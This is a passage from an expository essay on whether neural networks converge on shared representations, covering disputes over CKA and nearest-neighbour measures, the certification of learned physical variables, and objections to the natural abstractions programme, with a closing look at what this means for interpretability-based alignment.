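In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. One of their measures, mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, uses images paired with captions. For each pair, we list the ten other images closest to its image in the vision model's representation, and the ten other captions closest to its caption in the language model's representation. The score is the average share of pairs that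 the two lists have in common. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would score about $10/1023$, or 1%.

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two networks' complete tables of similarities between examples. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that wide networks can score highly on it by chance. If the activations were independent random numbers, with $d$ neurons in each network and $n$ examples, the score would be about

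$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

For 1,024 examples and 4,096 neurons, that is 0.8. Real activations are less evenly spread over their dimensions, so the effect is usually smaller. Depth adds another bias. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the images many times and recomputed the best match for each shuffle. They set a threshold that chance would rarely exceed, made it the new zero, and rescaled the scores so that perfect similarity remained 1. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks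 converge on which examples are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

A correlation of 0.85 means that more capable language models agree more with vision models, but the level of agreement may still be low. If overlap rose steadily from 5% to 10% as models improved, the correlation could be just as high.

### Disputes over the measures

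Later papers disagree about what converges. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. To separate these two differences, they built a global measure that ignores exact distances. It counts the links that two networks' minimum spanning trees share, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the examples. This measure also generally rose with capability after correction.

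They then gave shared links less weight when their lengths differed between the two networks. The trend weakened as they made this penalty stricter. In the strictest setting, though, a 1% difference in length reduces a link's weight to almost zero, so a flat trend there is weak evidence. The moderate settings are better evidence that distances converge less than neighbours do.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) question both revisions. About 88% of the tree links shared by vision and language models joined an example to its nearest neighbour, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeated a local one. They also argue that correcting a maximum over layers can itself remove a trend in CKA. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers at the middle and end of the language models,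 the corrected trend kept its original sign. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

Shi and colleagues also discuss a finding by Koepke and colleagues that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of examples. The ten nearest neighbours are 1% of a set of 1,000 examples but only 0.01% of a set of 100,000, so the larger test depends on much finer distinctions. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the set, overlap is more stable. On this reading, the models share a coarse arrangement of the examples but differ in the details, though the collapse may also have other causes.

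Some similarity between models may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA score of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. The paper attributes much of the similarity between trained models to their shared architecture and data statistics. The random models show that high CKA doesn't require learning. We can't infer from them how much of the 0.612 comes from architecture, because training may have replaced one source of similarity with another.

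*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), by contrast, calls the evidence for convergence across architectures and modalities "already overwhelming". It accepts that similarity measures are inconsistent with one another, but treats this as a reason to study how depth, width and modality affect them.

Even strong convergence wouldn't show that networks had found the world's own variables. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. Vision and language models also learn from photographs and sentences that people chose to produce, so their convergence might reflect what people tend to photograph and write about.

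None of these measures directly tests for natural latents. The theorem guarantees only that one latent is a function of another. If Alice stores a temperature and Bob stores its logarithm, they satisfy the theorem but disagree about distances. The weak evidence for shared distances therefore counts against a strong form of the Platonic hypothesis, but not against Wentworth and Lorell's result. A closer test would learn a translation between two networks' variables and check it on a new kind of input. The translation would have to be fairly simple, because Sutter and colleagues showed that a sufficiently flexible map can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

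Small networks that learn modular addition provide a different kind of evidence for convergence, but even there the number of shared algorithms depends on how abstractly we describe those algorithms.

### Certifying a learned variable

Physics provides a stricter test of whether a learned variable is a real feature of the world. *Certifying Learned Variables* (Freeborn, 2026) compares two quantities that machine learning found in physical systems.

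Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2018) trained a network on samples of the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets, to compress a small block of magnets into one variable while keeping as much information as possible about distant magnets. A gap between the block and the distant magnets prevented the network from relying on short-range details. It learned the majority rule, in which the new variable points the same way as most magnets in the block. By applying the rule repeatedly, the researchers estimated a critical exponent of $1.0 \pm 0.15$, consistent with the exact value of 1.

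The other quantity is softness, which predicts where particles in a glass-forming liquid are about to rearrange. It is a weighted sum of measurements of a particle's surroundings. In simulations, about 90% of the particles on the verge of rearranging had positive softness. Anyone can calculate it, but nobody has identified it with density, stress or any other known physical property.

Freeborn considers a variable certified when there is good reason to think that the relationship it governs would survive every change that ought to be irrelevant. Researchers must decide which changes are irrelevant without relying on the variable's successes, or they could blame every failure on a relevant change. For the Ising model, renormalisation identifies the irrelevant changes. Changing the shape of the lattice shouldn't matter, while changing the number of dimensions should. A theoretical result also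 links the training objective to the variables that dominate at long distances, and the network's estimate of the exponent agrees with the known value. Freeborn concludes that the learned coarse-graining is certified.

Physicists have no agreed theory of which differences between glasses should leave the relationship between softness and rearrangement unchanged, and further accurate predictions wouldn't supply one. In 2024, Swain and colleagues tested the softness procedure on a solvable model in which they knew the true energy barrier to rearrangement. With realistic amounts of data, the procedure predicted rearrangements accurately but systematically underestimated the barrier. Freeborn recommends suspending judgment on whether softness is a mere proxy.

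Freeborn doesn't discuss natural abstractions, but the Ising training objective resembles Wentworth's idea because it rewards a short summary of what matters at a distance. The certificate concerns the learned variable's role in the physics. Freeborn says the argument would be as strong if nobody could inspect the learned map, so it can succeed even if the network that found the variable has no privileged level.

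The features that interpretability researchers find in language models are currently more like softness. Researchers can calculate them and use them to predict behaviour, but have no independent theory of which changes to the model, data or wording should leave a feature's role intact. He also warns that certification doesn't show that a representation is uniquely privileged, because several variables can play the same role wherever the theory applies and differ elsewhere.

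### Objections to the hypothesis

Three researchers who reviewed Wentworth's programme in 2023 argued that its theorems supported much less than readers tended to assume. Their most important objection for interpretability is that the results cover information but not how a system encodes it. A good cipher preserves all the information in a message, but nobody without the key can feasibly read it. Similarly, two agents could have latents that carry the same information and still be unable to understand each other. Wentworth agreed and said that encoding had become his main focus. The 2025 theorem doesn't resolve the objection, because it guarantees that a translation exists without limiting how hard it is to compute.

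They also objected that the definitions depend on how one divides up the system. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, both near $+1$ or both near $-1$. Each particle's position shows which side they are on. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles. In that description only the centre of mass shows the side, so the redundancy has disappeared although nothing physical has changed.

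Wentworth replied that the world's local structure strongly favours some divisions, since nature rarely mixes the states of distant regions. One reviewer was tentatively sceptical, because the centre of mass is a reasonable variable that combines information from separate places. The 2025 theorem assumes that the agents agree on the parts, so it doesn't settle this dispute. A transformer's inputs have an obvious division into tokens, but the situation a text describes has no comparable division into parts.

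Another objection was that the early theorems covered infinite distances, whereas useful concepts apply at moderate ones. For example, a gear's speed matters across a workshop but is undetectable from another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this objection too, and the approximate conditions of 2025 partly address it because they apply to finite systems with stated errors.

The reviewers also wanted more experiments, and noted that no theorem showed the summaries to be low-dimensional. Wentworth conceded that he had claimed too much at one point. He defended his informal approach by saying that he was trying to find the right concepts quickly and that premature formality would get in the way. That is a fair reason, but working informally leaves outsiders with little evidence for the most important claims. A commenter added that the programme needed learning theory, since a claim about what all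 minds learn should account for which abstractions a learner can acquire from limited data and computation.

### What survives without a privileged internal level

The hypothesis's claim that the world has good summaries does not depend on facts about neural networks. Temperature would be a natural latent of a gas even if nobody had ever built a network. Feature dictionaries change across random seeds, which is a problem for anyone who treats one of them as the single right level of description, but it has no bearing on whether the world has good summaries.

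A weaker form of the claim about learners still holds. Earlier text affects a language model's continuation only through the model's activations, so the continuation is independent of the earlier text given all of those activations. The activations therefore meet the mediation condition. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem then implies that the activations determine any variable that one can read from either the earlier text or the continuation alone, such as which language they are in.

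But the theorem doesn't establish which neurons, directions or layers hold the variable, or whether it has a separate location. For example, the model described earlier kept writing in Spanish after researchers changed the language in its J-space, so the language was evidently available elsewhere too.

The claim about human concepts could also hold if it is read as a claim about what people and networks can both work out. If a word refers to a natural latent, a network that predicts the relevant parts of the world well enough must have the information needed to apply the word. But not every concept fits this pattern easily. For example, if a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on someone's floor, you can't tell from any one of them that there are three objects.

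If networks have no privileged level of description, natural abstractions would not make interpretability easy. Some alignment researchers would like to find the concept of something people value inside an AI system and then direct the system towards it. This requires the concept to be natural and the network to represent it in a form that people can find and change without disturbing everything else. Without a privileged level, researchers would have to look for that form afresh in each network, and perhaps separately for each concept.
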